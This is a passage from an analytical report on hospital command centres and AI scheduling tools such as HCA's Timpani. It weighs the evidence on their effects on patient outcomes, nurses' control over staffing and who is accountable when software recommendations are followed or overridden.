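Johnson and colleagues compared each stage of the project with the first half of 2018. The table shows the changes in percentage points, adjusted for existing trends and the pandemic. Deaths and readmissions (returns within 72 hours) are shares of emergency admissions.

| Stage at Bradford | Deaths, Bradford | Deaths, Huddersfield | Readmissions, Bradford | Readmissions, Huddersfield |
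|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient flow programme, from July 2018 | −1.4 | −2.0 | −2.7 | −0.6 |
| Tiles introduced, from May 2019 | −1.5 | −2.3 | −2.5 | +2.6 |
| Centre open, from December 2019 | −1.3 | −1.3 | −2.0 | +3.6 |
| Training resumed, from May 2021 | −2.5 | −3.1 | −0.7 | +2.2 |

Deaths fell at both Bradford and Huddersfield, and by at least as much at Huddersfield. The 5.6-point gap in readmissions after the centre opened favoured Bradford, but most of it came from a rise at Huddersfield, and Bradford's own readmissions had dropped before it introduced any tiles. When the researchers treated only the technology as the intervention, they found no significant effect on deaths, readmissions or infections after surgery.

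Patient flow didn't clearly improve either. Length of stay didn't change significantly at any stage. In the last stage, patients in the emergency department waited an estimated 62 minutes longer for treatment than in early 2018.

These estimates depend heavily on the statistical adjustments. The unadjusted wait rose by only about 12 minutes, from 2.0 to 2.2 hours. Similarly, the 2.5-point fall in the death rate must be relative to the model's predictions for the later period, because an average of only 1.5% of Bradford's emergency patients died in early 2018. The figures are therefore weak evidence of either harm or benefit.

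The results for data quality were worse. The share of emergency visits with no recorded treatment time rose from an average of 34% in early 2018 to 54% after the centre opened, then fell to 15% in the last stage. Johnson and colleagues attribute the rise to COVID-19, but the weekly share had already climbed from 30% in January 2018 to 67% in February 2020, before the pandemic had much effect on British hospitals. However, one manager said that the centre had led staff to use the records system correctly. Both may be true, since a ward's bed list can be accurate even when treatment times are missing in the emergency department.

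Staff accounts of the centre were much more positive than its measured results. Staff said it helped them place patients correctly the first time, spot those who were getting worse, and manage the hospital during the pandemic. Site coordinators used to sit in the emergency department, so staff with a problem on a surgical ward didn't think of going to them. One interviewee said that with the centre, you no longer "spend five phone calls tracking down somebody to help you". These accounts are believable evidence of better coordination, though many of the people quoted had senior roles in the project.

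The comparison also became weaker over time. Huddersfield had no plans for a command centre when the study began, but its staff visited Bradford and then built something similar, which left the later stages without a true comparison. Johnson and colleagues take this as a sign that the approach is valuable. It at least shows that managers found the idea attractive.

### What hospitals and vendors report

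Published accounts from other command centres describe better results. According to the AHA, AdventHealth cut the time from an emergency patient's admission to placement in a bed by more than 23 minutes between 2019 and autumn 2022. It also reduced the share of callers who gave up waiting from 8% to 3%. Three pilot hospitals at Sutter Health reported 29% more transfers and direct admissions in 2025, and 8% shorter emergency visits. *Effect of a hospital command centre on patient safety*, a paper on the Bradford data, cites a 46% improvement in transfers from other hospitals to Johns Hopkins Hospital, but notes that such early reports didn't come from systematic studies.

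Before-and-after figures like these can't isolate the effect of the software, because other things changed too. To prepare for the centre, Sutter standardised its hospitals' procedures for admissions, transfers and discharges. Some hospitals had been using admission orders and others bed requests, so a common procedure might have saved time even without the software. The share of abandoned calls may have fallen because more people were answering the phones. Hospitals may also open a command centre after an unusually bad year, in which case some improvement would be likely anyway.

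A single hospital's figures can be misleading. Bradford could have accurately reported that deaths fell after it launched its programme, but readers would have needed the data from Huddersfield to interpret that fall. *Can we improve healthcare with centralized management systems*, a review, found "strong support" for such systems in early results but noted that the literature was sparse. One of its examples is an information system in a New York emergency department, where the average visit shortened from 6.69 to 4.75 hours. That result may be weak evidence for the effects of a hospital-wide command centre.

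None of these figures measures the change in the charge nurse's workload. A patient may reach a bed 23 minutes sooner because the ward wasted less time, or because its nurses had less time to prepare.

### What nurse managers expect

Studies of AI in nursing management are more optimistic, but many report what managers hope for. Göktepe and Sarıköse (2025), in *Perspectives and Experiences of Nurse Managers on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 22 nurse managers in Türkiye, who described better workforce planning, easier tracking of patient flow and lighter workloads. The interviewers asked both what the advantages "could be" and what managers had seen, and the answers mix the two. The experiences they described were fairly modest. One manager used software to track supplies, another's hospital had a system that scored patients' risk of falls and infections, and a third said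 her workplace lacked the necessary computers.

Such studies often combine people with different jobs. Nine of the 22 were first-line managers, six were middle managers and seven were top managers, and the results don't separate charge nurses from the rest. A good forecast may save hours for a manager planning next month's staffing, but a charge nurse who is two nurses short this evening still has to phone people to find cover.

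Reviews have the same weakness. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Technology on Nurse Management*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Pérez-González and colleagues (2024) reviewed 14 studies and concluded that AI improves decisions and the use of resources, but they note that much of the evidence is conceptual discussion. Their listed search terms include "head nurse" and "frontline manager" but not "charge nurse". Another review, *Exploring the Intersection of Nursing Leadership and Artificial Intelligence*, also describes automation that would free nurses from administrative tasks. The two reviews don't independently confirm each other, because both rely partly on articles by Blouin and Clancy.

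More recent evidence hasn't filled the gap. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Developing a Future‐Ready Nursing Workforce* (Shaleah, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies, only two of them randomised or quasi-experimental. *Application of a Human Factors Systems Approach to Healthcare Control Centres* (Paterson, Chari and colleagues, 2024) found 73 papers on centres that manage patient flow, but concluded that design for the people who work in them was only starting to get attention.

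### From searching to judging?

Advocates of such systems often say that staff will spend less time looking for information and more time deciding what to do with it. Bradford's command centre provides some support for this. A site matron who sees an empty bed and a waiting patient on the same wall display can start by asking why the patient hasn't been assigned the bed.

Staff in the centre still searched for information almost constantly. Most of the interactions that Johnson and colleagues observed were about patient and bed numbers. One senior clinician filled in a form comparing the tile's figures with those in the live system. Much of the new work was therefore checking data, which takes some judgment but wouldn't be necessary if the data were reliable. They concluded that the team's understanding of the hospital was often ahead of what the screens showed.

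On the ward, new work could take up all the time saved. Suppose a charge nurse used to handle 20 two-minute calls about beds, and a display makes 12 of them unnecessary. She saves 24 minutes. If she must now promptly enter 15 bed changes, which take a minute each, and answer three three-minute calls from the centre, she spends the same 24 minutes on new work. The hospital may still benefit, because the emergency department learns about free beds sooner.

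The question can't be answered from Bradford, because nobody timed these tasks before the centre opened. A hospital planning to install such a system could repeat the Finnish think-aloud study before the change and again several months after. It should count calls and entries in the record as well as decisions, and include the bedside nurses, who may end up doing much of the charting.

Staff outside the ward can take over some monitoring. *Data Analytics and Administrative Decision-Making in Nursing Management* describes a programme at 21 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in California in which a remote team of nurses continuously monitors patients using a deterioration alert. That system is clinical, but a hospital could handle operational alerts the same way. The charge nurse would then get fewer messages, each from a colleague who had already looked into the problem.

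### Skill and awareness

*Situation awareness* means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Charge nurses build it largely by moving around. Singhal and colleagues found that the nurse in charge of the emergency department at Addenbrooke's Hospital looks for different things in each area during her rounds, and checks that she and her colleagues understand the situation in the same way. *How to be a very safe maternity unit* describes midwife coordinators at Southmead, in England, who monitor staffing and patient flow and know "the skill-mix inside out". *A First-line management team's strategies for sustaining resilience* describes an intensive care coordinator who moves freely around the unit and decides when to leave her managerial work to help at the bedside.

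If a display replaces those rounds, the charge nurse may know more about the hospital and less about her own ward. She could miss concerns like one raised at Bradford during a visit to the emergency department, when the shift leader told a site matron about a patient whose vital signs were acceptable but who "did not look well at all". The patient soon went to intensive care and was likely to die. A display based on vital signs would have given little warning.

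The matron heard about this patient because she had left the command centre, as Bradford's staff regularly did. The study therefore gives no sign that people in the centre lost touch with the wards. It suggests that they became more aware of the whole hospital, partly because colleagues in the same room read unusual figures aloud. Ward staff may have gained less, because some front-line leaders already had live data elsewhere and saw little use for the tiles. One tile largely repeated what the emergency department's own system showed.

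A charge nurse who lets software plan for her for two years may become worse at planning. This loss of skill is slower than the loss of awareness from looking at a screen all morning, which she can make up for by walking round the ward. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues list a decline in person-to-person communication as a threat from relying too much on technology, but they don't report a measured decline. The Bradford evaluation didn't test staff's skills. The intensive care experiment with misleading predictions isn't evidence of skill loss, because it tested nurses while the predictions were on the screen.

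Experienced staff may keep what they learned before the software arrived. Johnson and colleagues cite research on ambulance control rooms, where operators sometimes ignored the mapping system because they knew the roads well. An operator who has always used the system might never learn the roads, so the greater risk may be to nurses who are new to running a shift.

A hospital could use simulated shifts to test how the software affects a charge nurse's awareness and skill. To measure awareness, researchers would pause the simulation, hide the screens and ask her how many beds are free, which patient worries her most and who could take the next arrival. To measure skill, they would ask her to plan several hours without the software, and repeat the test a year later. Charge nurses on wards without the software would take the same tests, to show whether something else caused any change.

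### During an outage

If the system fails, the charge nurse has to take back the work it was doing. On a ward where the software only displays beds, she needs a current bed list and a phone. Where it also assigns patients and sends tasks to the pharmacy, she has to find out which tasks went out before the failure and make the remaining assignments herself.

Staff at Bradford happen to be fairly well prepared for a system failure because they write bed figures on a paper form at handover, carry it round the wards and phone for updates. They do this largely because they don't fully trust the screens. If the data became more reliable, the hospital might drop these habits as a waste of time and be less prepared for a failure. A nurse manager's ability to take back control also matters when the software is running but wrong. *Using AI to Predict Patients' Length of Stay*, which asked recovery-unit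 staff what they would need from a planned system, recommends building in manual controls for this reason.

A frozen screen can be more dangerous than a blank one, because everyone knows to start phoning when the screen is blank. If the display stops updating at 14:00 but still looks normal, a charge nurse may send a patient at 15:00 to a bed that was filled at 14:30. Prominently showing the time of the last update would help, as would an alarm when the data stop arriving.

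Johnson and colleagues also recall the London Ambulance Service, which introduced a new command system in 1992 and abandoned it after days of chaos. Because the system failed at launch, staff had recently worked without it. But a hospital that has used the same software for several years may have many nurses who have never run a shift without it.

A hospital can prepare for an outage inexpensively by printing the bed list and staff assignments every few hours and having each charge nurse practise running part of a quiet shift from paper. It also needs extra staff for the hours after the system returns, to enter every move and discharge that happened during the outage. The paper list will be more accurate than the screen until they finish.

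## Do charge nurses keep control over staffing and assignments?

Charge nurses still mostly decide which nurse cares for which patient, but in some hospitals software and central offices have more influence over how many nurses work a shift and which ones. Nurses at HCA Healthcare say they can no longer get a bad schedule changed locally, while the company says nursing leaders make the final decisions. Neither side has published the figures needed to settle this. Other hospitals use scheduling software to give nurses more say over their shifts, so the loss of control probably depends more on who can change the schedule than on the software.

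### Feeling in control and being able to change the plan

In 1979, the sociologist Robert Karasek argued that a job is most stressful when its demands are heavy and the worker has little control. By control he meant the authority to make decisions and the chance to use one's skills. In a 1999 review, Margot van der Doef and Stan Maes found considerable support for this claim, but less consistent evidence that control makes heavy demands less harmful. A charge nurse's job is demanding with or without software. If the software takes away control and the demands stay the same, strain should increase, according to Karasek's model.

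Researchers usually measure control by asking workers whether they make their own decisions and have a say in what happens at work. This measures their *sense of control*, which can differ from their authority to override recommendations. A charge nurse who agrees with nearly every proposal may feel in control until she tries to reject one and can't. Another may be free to reject any proposal but feel powerless because her manager questions her each time she does.

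Even with the formal power to change a staffing plan, a charge nurse needs someone to bring in, time to find that person, and enough standing to win an argument. The nursing leaders in the emergency department that Hu and colleagues studied were free to add nurses, but on 41% of day shifts they said they couldn't find enough. At Addenbrooke's Hospital, the nurse and the physician in charge were meant to be equals, but the physician prevailed when they disagreed.

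A schedule made weeks earlier also limits how a charge nurse can assign patients. Suppose a ward has eight very ill patients whom only experienced nurses can look after, and each nurse can take at most four. With two experienced nurses on the shift, there are 70 ways to divide the patients between them. With one, there is no way to cover all eight, even though the charge nurse still has the authority to assign patients.

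### How Timpani makes a schedule

The most public dispute about control concerns Timpani, the scheduling tool that HCA Healthcare built with the data company Palantir. HCA describes it as a "rules-based logic algorithm". Each nurse's profile lists the roles they can fill and the shifts they prefer. The software combines these profiles with forecasts of patient numbers to generate a schedule, which a manager then reviews, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How HCA Healthcare, Palantir use data to generate nurses' schedules*.

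Fierce Healthcare's *How AI is already playing a role* (2025) reported that nearly 100 HCA hospitals had introduced Timpani, the company's scheduling tool. By November 2026 more than 130 had it, or about two thirds of HCA's hospitals, according to company figures in El Financiero's *IA 'esclaviza' a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg story. HCA's finance chief, Michael Marks, said in 2025 that the rollout had shown how hard it is to "change behavior on the ground".

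The software seems to save managers a lot of time. In the early account by Becker's Hospital Review, it cut the time spent making schedules from 10–20 hours a month to one hour. Michael Schlosser, the HCA executive who leads the company's digital projects, gives a more modest figure in *HCA Healthcare's strategic approach to scaling artificial intelligence* (2026). He writes that a tool used in more than 1,000 nursing departments cut the work at one site to two or three hours per scheduling cycle.

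Some charge nurses have benefited directly from scheduling software. Kalli Lynch, a clinical nurse coordinator in a newborn intensive care unit, told HCA Healthcare's magazine in 2025 that Timpani helped her create schedules without hassle. Staff can also change schedules electronically from anywhere, according to the magazine. At her hospital, the person who ran the shift apparently also helped make the schedule.

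### What nurses told Wired and the AI Now Institute

In October 2026, nurses at other HCA hospitals gave the magazine Wired a much less favourable account, which Bot Mutiny's *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026) summarises. Amber Retzloff, a critical care nurse in Florida, said she had requested 50 specific 12-hour shifts over four months and that more than half the time the software gave her different ones, often on consecutive days. She also said she had recently worked shifts with four inexperienced colleagues, and that the sickest patients had to wait while she helped those colleagues with easier cases. Other nurses said that shifts often had too few staff, particularly on Sundays, and that they now spent more time trying to trade shifts.

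The complaint most relevant to control is about who can change a schedule. Nurses told Wired that some local managers could edit Timpani's schedules at first, but that a central team at HCA's Nashville headquarters now handles problem shifts and reviews appeals without speaking to the nurse. Retzloff and Lee Barker, an HCA nurse in Missouri, said that after the team refuses an appeal, attempts to swap shifts succeed only about half the time.

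Even a successful swap leaves the same number of nurses on the shift, so it can't fix a shortage. If a charge nurse sees on Thursday that Sunday will be two nurses short, she needs to reach someone who can add nurses by then.

Nurses interviewed for the AI Now Institute's November report made similar complaints. According to *研究：部分工会护士反映医院AI工具可能在“帮倒忙”* (2026), a brief from the Chinese financial news service 格隆汇, they described six shifts in a row, leave requests that were ignored, and one intensive care shift that the software left severely short of staff. Wells and Park, who wrote the report, held eight focus groups with 16 registered nurses from six states and a workshop with about 60 nurses.

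HCA told Wired that nursing leaders, not Timpani, make the final scheduling decisions. It rejected the claim that Timpani is designed to cut staffing to the detriment of patients, and said it keeps improving the tool based on nurses' feedback. In response to the AI Now report, HCA said that the opinions of 16 union members can't measure how well the software works, and that the software has saved nursing leaders a great deal of time.

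HCA and the nurses could both be right about who decides. Even if a manager approves every schedule and a nurse sits on the team in Nashville, the charge nurse who runs Sunday's shift may be unable to change the schedule. To settle the question, HCA would have to specify which nursing leaders can change a schedule and how quickly.

### How far to trust each side

All the participants in the AI Now study belonged to National Nurses United, a union in which Retzloff and Barker are leaders. The union represents about 10,000 of HCA's 100,000 nurses. About 500 union nurses at Barker's psychiatric centre have filed a grievance over how HCA treats their scheduling preferences.

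The union opposes Palantir more generally. National Nurses United's *Nurses hold nationwide civil disobedience actions to demand 'Palantir Out!'* (2026) describes protests in eight cities in August against hospitals' and politicians' ties to the company. HCA nurses protested in Tampa on December 2 to demand that HCA end its Palantir contracts, according to WGCU's *Protest targets Palantir software at HCA hospitals* (2026).

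Nurses recruited from such a union are probably more critical than HCA nurses in general. Wells and Park acknowledge that their sample is too small to show how common these experiences are or to compare types of hospital. But if the software really left an intensive care unit severely short of nurses, HCA should find out why, even if most nurses like their schedules.

HCA has its own interest in the result, and its averages don't address the main complaints. In 2025, HCA said it met 98% of requests for days off. More recently, it said Timpani schedules nurses to work on an average of 1% of their "red days", the days they ask to have off. Barker said that less than a year after Timpani arrived, essentially every nurse at the facility had been assigned to work on a red day.

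Both claims can be true. If 100 nurses each mark 100 red days a year, 1% is 100 broken requests. The same average could mean one broken request for every nurse, which would fit Barker's account, or 20 each for five nurses, which would be much less fair.

The 1% doesn't cover Retzloff's complaint, because she was asking to work particular shifts. HCA could grant 99% of requests for days off and still refuse most requests like hers. A full-time nurse with three 12-hour shifts a week works about 50 shifts in four months, so Retzloff may have been trying to choose nearly her whole schedule.

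Schlosser has also written that over 98% of schedules include a mix of skill and experience. If he is counting single shifts, a unit with two shifts a day could still have about one shift a month without that mix. A schedule covering several weeks, if that is what he is counting, might be included in the 98% even if it had only new nurses working one Sunday.

Neither side seems to have published how often managers change Timpani's schedules, how many appeals nurses make and win, or whether understaffing got worse on units that adopted it. Barker said that several colleagues quit over Timpani and that injuries at work rose in its first year, while Schlosser wrote that Timpani has increased retention. Neither gave a comparison with similar hospitals that didn't have the tool.

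HCA could make such a comparison because it introduced Timpani in waves. But a former HCA data science manager alleges in a lawsuit that the company routinely deleted the data the tool uses, and that this prevented audits. HCA had not formally responded in court when Wired published its article. The union says the company has also rejected its requests for information.

### Can nurses change a score they disagree with?

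Some hospitals base staffing on *acuity scores*, which estimate how much care each patient needs. In *Risky Business* (Hwang, 2024), a union magazine article, nurses describe systems that analyse their charting every four or five hours to predict staffing needs for the next shift. They say these systems miss care that nurses haven't had time to record. A nurse at a San Francisco hospital said she taught patients throughout their stay, but the system counted this teaching only when a discharge was under way.

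Small omissions from the score can leave a ward one nurse short. If 24 patients each need three hours of nursing in a 12-hour shift, the ward needs 72 hours, or six nurses. If the score omits half an hour of care per patient, the software will calculate 60 hours and recommend five. The charge nurse then starts the shift with five nurses, and the display shows the ward as fully staffed.

National Nurses United surveyed its members between January 18 and March 4, 2024, and more than 2,300 responded. Advisory Board (2024) reports that half said their employer used algorithms to determine patient acuity. Of these, 69% said their own assessments differed from the computer's. The figure doesn't show how often they differed or by how much.

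The survey has two results on override authority, each for a different group:

| Nurses asked | What they could not change | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Those in facilities with devices that record patients' images and sounds | Automated assessments, such as pain scores | 29% |
| Those in facilities that predict outcomes, complications or discharge needs | The predicted scores | 40% |

Hwang presents the 29% as a figure for AI systems in general, but it covers only the recording devices. The 40% is closer to the charge nurse's work because it includes discharge needs, but it concerns changing a score rather than staffing. A charge nurse might send help without correcting a wrong score, or correct the score and have nobody to send.

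The survey also found that 60% of respondents disagreed with a statement that began "I trust my employer will implement AI with patient safety", according to OR Manager's *Nurse union survey* (2024). Their answers may reflect their relations with their employer as much as their experience with software. The union published the results with a demand for an immediate pause on AI in health care, and Tech Policy Press' *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* describes it as more opposed to AI than most American unions. The survey is good evidence that some nurses face scores they can't change, but it can't show what share of American nurses do.

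Later surveys also don't show whether nurses were able to override recommendations. In one, reported in *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched* (Diaz, 2026), 65% of nursing professionals reported behavioural tracking. In another, *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust*, 60% of nurses with AI tools at work said their employer hadn't trained them adequately. Tracking and inadequate training could both discourage overrides.

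At Keck Medicine, a hospital group in Los Angeles, the old acuity system let nurses add reasons why a patient needed more care. When the hospital announced a less transparent replacement, nurses demanded to bargain and prepared to picket. Management then issued a memo stating that only a registered nurse could make the final decision about the nursing hours needed.

But Allysha Shin, a nurse in the neurological intensive care unit and a union board member, told Hwang that the unit was losing hours for resource nurses because the system didn't count enough work to justify them. Her unit can admit six to eight patients in a shift, and management said it would staff only for the patients already there. The memo gave nurses grounds to object, but Shin said they would have to enforce it themselves.

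### Control, burnout and turnover

NYU Rory Meyers College of Nursing's *Scheduling is Everything* describes a study, led by Amy Witkoski Stimpfel, of nurses' and managers' views on scheduling. Staff nurses linked scheduling problems to poorer health, conflict between work and family, and thoughts of leaving. They valued flexibility, fairness and having a say. Stimpfel told Daily Nurse (*Scheduling Is Everything*) that morale falls and turnover rises when managers consistently ignore nurses' preferences.

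The study concerns scheduling in general, so it supports the nurses' view that preferences matter but doesn't show that software handles them worse than managers did. The Roosevelt Institute's *The Hospital as a Site of Struggle* argues that AI has added to nurses' stress instead of relieving burnout. But it cites National Nurses United for its account of staffing and scheduling tools, so it shouldn't count as independent support for the union's claims.

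Nobody seems to have published a controlled study of how scheduling or assignment software affects nurses' sense of control, burnout or turnover. Such a study would need to survey charge nurses and bedside nurses separately, because the software might give bedside nurses more control over their days off while leaving charge nurses with less control over who works on Sundays.

### When software gives nurses more say

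Los Angeles County describes a system with some of the features that HCA nurses say they lack. Between 2021 and 2023, LA General Medical Center replaced paper-heavy scheduling with a mobile tool called ASTER, which nurses can use to request time off, pick up extra shifts and swap directly with colleagues. The county is describing its own hospital favourably, but these features do give nurses some control over when they work.

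Software may revive *self-scheduling*, in which nurses choose their own shifts within agreed limits. Hospitals probably saw it as a way to keep staff during a shortage in the early 1980s, but it had become less popular by the end of the century. One theory in Becker's Hospital Review is that it was too complicated to run on paper, a problem that software could largely solve.

These tools can also help the charge nurse. Lynch said that HCA's mobile app notifies nurses when a unit needs extra help and lets them pick up the shift. If nurses respond through the app, the charge nurse has fewer calls to make. She may then have more practical control over staffing than a charge nurse who has broad authority to call people in but no quick way to find them.

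A shared set of rules can also protect staff from favouritism. When nurses at some of UCSF's busiest infusion centres picked their own patients, workloads became uneven. If a charge nurse makes the assignments herself, staff may suspect her of giving her friends the easy patients. She can answer that suspicion more easily if everyone can see how the software divides the work, and she will probably have fewer arguments. No hospital seems to have measured whether such disputes become less common.

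The rules still have to define fairness, and reasonable definitions conflict. Suppose one nurse asks for 20 days off and another asks for 4, and the unit has to refuse 6 of the 24. If each nurse loses the same share of her requests, the first loses 5 days and the second loses 1. If each loses the same number of days, both lose 3, and the second nurse gets only 1 of the days she wanted. The equal-share rule looks better here, but it rewards nurses who add requests they don't care about.

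Strict rules also make it harder for charge nurses to be kind. A charge nurse may want to give an easy assignment to a nurse whose mother has just died, which an outsider could mistake for favouritism. Stimpfel recommends applying preferences consistently and being open about unpopular shifts, but being flexible when a nurse's health or well-being is at stake. To do this, a hospital needs both rules and a person who can make exceptions.

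### Arrangements that preserve control

Hospitals can leave staff with some control in several ways, and each solves a different problem.

| Arrangement | What it helps with | What it doesn't solve |
|---|---|---|
| Staff help to set the rules | Bad assumptions that affect every schedule | Tonight's exceptions |
| Nurses swap or pick up shifts | Personal conflicts and some shortages | Shifts that nobody wants |
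| A central team reviews appeals | Consistency across hospitals | Urgent or local problems |
| A named person can change the plan on the shift | Problems that arise that day | A lack of available nurses |
| Overrides carry no penalty | Fear of using the authority | Mistaken overrides |

Each hospital needs some way to change the software's rules after it arrives, even if staff helped design it. HCA Healthcare says it asked colleagues what they needed before it built Timpani, starting at a hospital in Orlando, and that nurses wanted it to prioritise the mix of experience on each unit. Some nurses now complain about that mix. Nurses in Orlando can't anticipate every problem in a psychiatric centre in Missouri. In Hagland's interview, Brad Goettl of the American Nurses Enterprise also wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI.

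Hospitals can probably handle problems during a shift best by giving a named person enough authority to act without asking. At night, the charge nurse is the obvious choice. The hospital can still limit her spending. In Stavanger, for example, the charge nurse has written authority to call in more nurses, up to a total of nine. A limit like this is easier to use than a general promise that nurses have the final say, because she and her manager don't have to argue about whether it covers the case.

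A penalty can be as simple as a slow procedure. In one of the earlier break-even examples, accepting a bad recommendation costs 60 minutes of delay and rejecting a good one costs 20. An override is then worthwhile if the chance *p* that the recommendation is wrong exceeds 25%. If every override also takes the charge nurse *K* minutes, the condition becomes

60*p* > 20(1 − *p*) + *K*, which is the same as *p* > (20 + *K*)/80.

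Requiring a 20-minute appeal to headquarters raises the charge nurse's threshold for overriding a recommendation from 25% to 50%. She would then let many doubtful recommendations stand, and her low override rate might be mistaken for agreement. Requiring a 30-second note instead raises the threshold only to about 26%, so the hospital can learn why she disagreed without discouraging her much from overriding.

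Even without penalties, overrides should still be reviewed, because some will be mistaken and some will protect one ward at another's expense. But if managers use the same records to discipline charge nurses, the nurses will probably override less often and give less honest reasons. Managers would do better to review patterns over several months and ask charge nurses which changes they wanted but didn't attempt, since the software won't log those.

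## Who answers for a recommendation that is followed or overridden?

According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's computer system flagged her for sepsis. The charge nurse told Hart to take the patient to a room immediately, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart then noticed a dialysis catheter below the patient's collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he warned that the standard large dose of fluid might collect in her lungs. The charge nurse pointed to the alert and repeated the instruction, but Hart refused. A physician overheard them and ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding much fluid.

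This is Hart's account, without the charge nurse's side. The hospital said it couldn't comment on a specific case, but that AI supports its staff's judgment and doesn't supersede it. In an earlier version, in IBJ's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, the patient received a slow infusion of fluids after the physician stepped in. The two versions may describe the same treatment, since nurses give dopamine as a slow infusion. Neither version includes how the patient did afterwards, and nobody can know whether the standard dose would have harmed her.

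The message became firmer at each step. The alert meant that the patient might have sepsis. The protocol specified a standard treatment for suspected sepsis, and the charge nurse told Hart to give it. By then, Hart could not question the prediction without disobeying the person running the shift. The alert also didn't address his objection, because even confirming sepsis would not have shown how much fluid the patient could tolerate.

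Operational recommendations can lose their uncertainty in the same way. A forecast may give a patient a 60% chance of leaving by two o'clock. A bed manager may then plan on that time, and the charge nurse may instruct staff to have the patient out by two. A bedside nurse who objects may never learn that the deadline came from an uncertain forecast.

### From the vendor to the bedside

Suppose software proposes lending an experienced nurse from ward A to ward B for the evening. If the charge nurse on ward A agrees, a patient there may come to harm because the remaining nurses are new. If she refuses, a patient on ward B may come to harm because nobody had time to check on him. In either case, several people and organisations would have contributed to the harm.

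| Who | Followed, and a patient on ward A is harmed | Overridden, and a patient on ward B is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Did the software account for experience? | Did the message explain how short ward B was? |
| Hospital | Did it test the software and leave time to check proposals? | Did it have anyone else to send? |
| Manager | Did she press the charge nurse to agree? | Did she look for another solution after the refusal? |
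| Charge nurse | Did she know that her ward couldn't spare the nurse? | Did she have a specific reason, and did she pass it on? |
| Bedside nurse | Did she say that she couldn't manage safely? | Did she call for help when she fell behind? |

In the United States, a hospital is generally liable for its employees' negligence at work, so it usually pays the damages. But a nursing board acts against an individual nurse's licence, and a manager disciplines an individual employee, so the charge nurse may have a lot to lose personally even when the hospital pays.

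Uneven blame can also change her decisions. Suppose a wrong override and a wrong acceptance do equal harm to patients. By the break-even rule, she should override whenever the recommendation is more likely to be wrong than right. But if her manager blames her four times as much for a wrong override, she protects herself best by overriding only when the chance of an error exceeds

4 / (1 + 4) = 80%.

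If the manager instead blames the charge nurse four times as much for wrongly accepting a recommendation as for wrongly overriding one, her threshold for overriding falls to a 20% chance that the recommendation is wrong, and she will reject many sound recommendations.

### The moral crumple zone

In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term *moral crumple zone* to describe how blame can fall on people who work with automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples included the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

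A charge nurse could easily become a "crumple zone", a person who is blamed for an automated system's failure despite having little control over it. She didn't choose the software, often can't see how it produced the recommendation, and may have only seconds to respond, but her name is the one recorded next to "accepted". If an inquiry stops at that record, the hospital may retrain her and leave the software unchanged.

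Nurses have some reason to worry about personal blame. In March 2022, a Tennessee jury convicted the nurse RaDonda Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and abuse of an impaired adult after a fatal medication error. According to Fortune (2022), both sides agreed that her mistakes were unintentional, and such prosecutions are very rare. Vaught had used the override function on an electronic medicine cabinet and taken out the wrong drug. She said such overrides were routine at the hospital, and prosecutors didn't charge the hospital. But she missed a warning on the vial, so she had more control over the outcome than the operators Elish had in mind. The comparison with AI is also limited because the cabinet made no prediction.

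The main reply to Elish's argument is that patients need a responsible professional at the bedside. If nurses could excuse a decision by saying "the software told me to," they would have less reason to check the software's advice. In its 2022 position statement on AI, the American Nurses Association (ANA) holds nurses accountable for their practice even when technology fails. Hart's refusal fits this view, since he treated the patient's safety as his own responsibility despite the alert and a direct instruction.

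The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a nurse can be responsible for what she controls without being responsible for everything the system does. Suppose the software sends a charge nurse 40 proposals in a shift and each takes three minutes to check, for a total of two hours. If the hospital leaves her 30 minutes, she can check ten, and the hospital has in effect decided that the other 30 proposals will go through unchecked. It is fair to ask her why she accepted a bad proposal that she checked, but the hospital should answer for the ones she had no time to check.

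### American law on the nurse's judgment

A nurse's licence carries duties that apply whatever the software recommends and that software can't take over. California's regulations, for example, require registered nurses to delegate tasks according to subordinates' preparation and capability, and to act to change decisions that go against a patient's interests. A charge nurse who assigned a patient on a ventilator to a nurse without the right training could hardly defend the assignment by saying that software proposed it. The Washington State Nurses Association's *Sorry AI, you can't call yourself a nurse* (2026) describes a state law, in force since June, that allows only licensed humans to use nursing titles and provide nursing services.

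Some older laws protect nurses who refuse an assignment. In Texas, a nurse who believes that an assignment would breach her duty to a patient can invoke "safe harbor" and request a review by other nurses. Her employer may not retaliate against her for a request made in good faith. The procedure should also apply to an assignment that software first proposed, although it doesn't mention AI.

California came close to creating a specific right to override in 2026. Under Assembly Bill 1979, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, health facilities must take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed professionals keep their independent judgment when software informs a patient's care. Each facility's or professional's regulator enforces these duties, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), which covers the July version of the bill. The law takes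 effect on January 1, 2027 (Reed Smith, *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*).

On the same day, Newsom vetoed a companion bill that went further. The June version of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026) would have barred employers from retaliating against a worker solely because she overrode, or relied on, the output of clinical software. It would also have barred developers and hospitals from arguing in court that a nurse's failure to override bad advice was a *superseding cause*, meaning a later event that ends their own liability. They could still have presented evidence that she shared the fault.

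The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* objects that the bill would have prevented hospitals from taking action against a worker "even when a patient is harmed". A reasonable override could have led to such harm. But the June text kept the worker's duty to meet the standard of care, so a hospital could presumably still have disciplined her for a careless override. Newsom's stated objection was that the state's Labor Commissioner would have had to decide questions about clinical standards. His message didn't discuss the liability provision, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026).

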